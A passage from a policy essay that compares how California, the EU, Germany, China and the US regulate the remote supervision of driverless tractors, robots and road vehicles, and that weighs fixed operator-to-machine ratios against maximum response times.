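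California therefore requires an operator on each machine when workers are nearby, but sets no limit on machines per operator when no workers are nearby. If a worker walks back into the orchard for a forgotten ladder, the job could become unlawful, and the person monitoring eight sprayers on a laptop might be the only one in a position to notice.

The memo's limits are also uncertain. Six driverless robots treat vines with ultraviolet light at night near Hopland in Mendocino County. The county's agricultural commissioner believes this counts as work in an empty field, but Cal/OSHA has not confirmed it.

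In November 2024 the board ordered its staff to set up an advisory committee of growers, manufacturers, unions and researchers. The committee found almost no injury data from anywhere, largely because accident records don't distinguish driverless tractors from ordinary ones. In late 2025 the staff presented four options, as Agri-Pulse reports:

- allow only light, slow, low-powered machines near people
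- require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing
- require Cal/OSHA to approve every machine before it goes on sale, with prompt reporting of accidents and near misses
- make no new rules for now

None of the options, as reported, addressed how many machines one person could supervise.

Growers and manufacturers disliked the first three. Michael Miiller of the state's winegrape growers' association warned that hundreds of applications would overwhelm Cal/OSHA. An investor added that start-ups raising money every 18 months can't wait a year for a permit. Rob Carrion, a union representative, wanted more information on accidents and near misses.

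Miiller also described a deadlock in which unions demand data from Californian farms that existing law makes impossible to collect. This is somewhat overstated, because a variance allows that kind of trial, and Monarch obtained one. But the variance took 19 months to negotiate and covered two farms, and the tests were then run in fields without workers. A larger trial on unionized farms, with independent observers, would address more of the unions' objections than another petition.

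The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board had not opened formal rulemaking by the end of August 2026. Its *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* lists a new stakeholder meeting on autonomous farm equipment for 1 December 2026, so the 1977 rule still applied in late 2026.

### European machinery and German roads

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, set to apply from 20 January 2027, puts the main obligation on the manufacturer. Autonomous mobile machinery must have a "supervisory function" that sends information and alerts to a person at a distance. That person can stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position, but only when they can see the area where it is working, directly or on camera.

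The regulation sets no ratio of machines to supervisors, no qualification for the supervisor and no response time in seconds. The requirement to see the area before restarting a machine addresses one of the dangers in the mines. Tractors have their own EU approval law, so the regulation matters more for harvesters, field robots and construction machines. The manufacturer must meet these design requirements, while other laws determine who compensates an injured worker.

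Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021, provided that a "technical supervisor" is available. The supervisor can switch off the automated driving system, and approves or refuses a manoeuvre when the vehicle can't continue by itself. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously, because the vehicle must signal when it needs a decision. If the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers and take steps to protect traffic without undue delay.

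A 2022 ordinance requires technical supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, and a driving licence. German law doesn't limit how many vehicles each may supervise. A court can interpret "without undue delay" according to the circumstances, but a company can't tell in advance from that wording whether a three-minute queue is acceptable. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, is liable for injuries, and the victim doesn't have to prove fault. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor.

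### California's new road rules

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. They also open the state's roads to heavy driverless trucks, which the Teamsters union strongly opposed, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*

California's rules treat remote drivers and remote assistants separately, but companies must train both, and both need a driving licence. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV has confirmed that a foreign licence counts, so Waymo's staff in the Philippines can meet that requirement. Remote drivers and assistants must be able to immobilise the vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from first responders.

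California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the agency changed its definitions of the two roles to match SAE's after comments from the industry. Under these definitions, an assistant who wrongly tells a car that a school bus has no active signals still counts as giving advice, even if the result is dangerous.

The distinction also affects working hours. Someone who drives a heavy truck remotely may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period on duty. This limit would not apply to Aurora's specialists, who only advise its trucks and work 12-hour shifts. It also does not apply to people who drive robotaxis remotely.

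Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. The person who answers must have situation awareness of the vehicle, so a call-centre employee who can only take a message doesn't satisfy the rule. Waymo's hotline fell far short of this standard during the San Francisco blackout.

The deadline covers the hotline and the voice link on the vehicle, but not the vehicle's own requests. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), objected that a draft of the rules set no staff-to-vehicle ratio and no limits on latency or on how many vehicles a remote driver could operate at once. In a second letter, SFMTA (2025) complained that a revised draft still set no deadline for answering a vehicle's requests. The Assembly's account of the final rules mentions none of these limits.

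California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a draft from January, required applications for driverless operation to describe the response times of remote assistance and state the average and maximum latency. If one company took three times as long as another, the DMV could then ask why, even without a limit. The DMV can also now restrict a company's fleet size, area or hours, whereas previously its only formal options were to suspend or revoke a permit.

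Reports of stopped vehicles may be misleading. A company has to report an "immobilisation" only if someone retrieves the vehicle or drives it away, on the spot or remotely. SFMTA warned that a car could wait 10, 20 or 30 minutes for a remote assistant, then drive on by itself without appearing in the reports. Under this definition, Waymo might have had to report only the 63 or so manual retrievals in the San Francisco blackout, and none of the stops after which the car drove on by itself.

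The 30-second rule may also be inadequate when several vehicles stop together. SFMTA describes firefighters arriving at an overturned car to find as many as five or six driverless vehicles nearby. Because the firefighters couldn't tell from outside whether the vehicles would move, they had to put up barriers to protect themselves and the injured. Calling a remote assistant about each vehicle would have taken time they needed for the patients. An earlier draft required a status indicator that first responders could read from outside, but the DMV removed the requirement after industry objections.

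The company, rather than the individual operator, answers to the DMV under these rules. For testing, the January draft required the company to prove it could pay $5 million in damages. When a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic law, police can send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, but the rules don't specify a penalty. SFMTA also asked how police would interview a remote driver in another country after a serious crash, or check whether the driver was sober.

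### China's ratio of one to three

Trial guidelines that China's Ministry of Transport issued in December 2023 allow fully driverless taxis to use remote safety operators in areas that a city government has approved. There must be at least one operator for every three vehicles. The operators need training and the professional permit for their type of transport work.

Companies now report many more vehicles per operator, such as 40 at WeRide and 20 at Pony AI. This suggests that cities have allowed more than three, or that companies count differently from the ministry, but it doesn't show that the ministry has changed its guidelines.

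Separate rules govern liability. Under a 2022 regulation in Shenzhen, the owner or manager of a driverless car pays compensation first when the car is at fault, and can then recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the accident.

### The missing US federal standard

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. In March 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) announced that he would introduce a bill with standards for where remote staff work, their qualifications, the latency of their connection and what companies must report. The announcement includes no ratio of vehicles to operators and no maximum waiting time. A latency limit would require a picture to reach an operator quickly, but the vehicle could still wait ten minutes for an operator to become free.

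No law requires companies to follow the industry's own guidance, such as the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's best practice, which TÜV SÜD used to audit Waymo. Markey found that the seven companies differed widely in their operators' qualifications and in latency, so the guidance has not produced common practice in those areas.

| Rule | Machines per operator | What it requires | Operator's qualification | Response time |
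|---|---|---|---|---|
| California farm rule | One, in effect | An operator at the controls | None stated | None |
| Monarch's variance | No ratio, but only three tractors | Video checks after alerts and twice an hour | Training, including first aid | No general deadline |
| EU Machinery Regulation | None | Alerts, and controls to stop the machine safely | None | None in seconds |
| German road law | None | A person to approve manoeuvres and help after a stop | Technical qualification and driving licence | Without undue delay |
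| California road rules | None mentioned | Staff who can stop the vehicle and follow first responders' instructions | Driving licence and training | 30 seconds for emergency officials |
| Chinese guidelines | Three | Remote safety operators for driverless taxis | Professional permit and training | None stated |

### A fixed ratio or a maximum response time

The advantage of a fixed ratio is that an inspector can check it before anything goes wrong. It also limits the queue in the worst case. If every vehicle requests help at once, the last one waits while the operator deals with all the others:

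longest wait = (vehicles per operator − 1) × time per request

If one operator takes half a minute per request and all the vehicles send requests at once, the last of three vehicles waits one minute and the last of 20 waits nine and a half minutes. One operator for every three vehicles would have given a fleet like Waymo's a large reserve capacity during the blackout.

On an ordinary day, most of that reserve would sit idle. If each vehicle needs three minutes of help every two hours, an operator with three vehicles is busy for four and a half minutes an hour. A fixed ratio also gives a company no credit for reducing how much help its vehicles need, because a company whose vehicles rarely get stuck has to hire as many people as one whose vehicles stop at every set of road works.

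If the law sets a maximum response time, each company can decide how to meet it. Suppose a regulator requires an answer within two minutes, even during a surge, and each request takes half a minute. If every vehicle might request help at once, a company can have no more than five running vehicles per operator. If it can show that no reasonably foreseeable event would make more than a fifth of its vehicles request help at once, it can have 25. The company could limit simultaneous requests to that level by programming its vehicles to cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without requesting help, which is roughly what Waymo did.

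SFMTA asked for monthly figures on how many emergency calls companies answer within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes. Similar figures for vehicles' requests for help would be useful, but monthly totals can obscure a short period of long waits. If a company gets 160,000 requests in a month and 1,600 of them wait half an hour during one blackout, it has still answered 99 percent promptly. A regulator should therefore look at the worst hour as well as the month, and could require a drill in which a large part of the fleet requests help at once.

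A deadline also pushes operators to answer quickly, which is risky, as the wrong answer in Austin shows. A rule could allow more time for questions where a wrong answer would be dangerous, as long as the vehicle is waiting somewhere safe. Regulators would also need to check a sample of the answers, since a company could otherwise meet the deadline by hurrying its staff. The clock should keep running after an operator opens the request, because a car that is still blocking an ambulance hasn't yet been helped.

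A required response time is harder to apply to remote monitoring because there is no request to measure it from. If an operator never notices that a tractor is sowing no seed, no delay is recorded. A limit on the number of machines per operator makes more sense, though the experiments don't support one number for every job. A regulator could set a provisional limit and raise it for a company whose operators reliably notice staged faults over a full shift.

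On a farm, a stopped tractor can usually wait, so a deadline for answering every alert would achieve little. Rules on who may restart the tractor, and on checking that nobody is beside it, would prevent more injuries. On busy roads, the law also needs to specify where a vehicle may stop if it loses its connection, as may have happened in Wuhan, because neither a limit on vehicles per operator nor a response deadline would help in that case.
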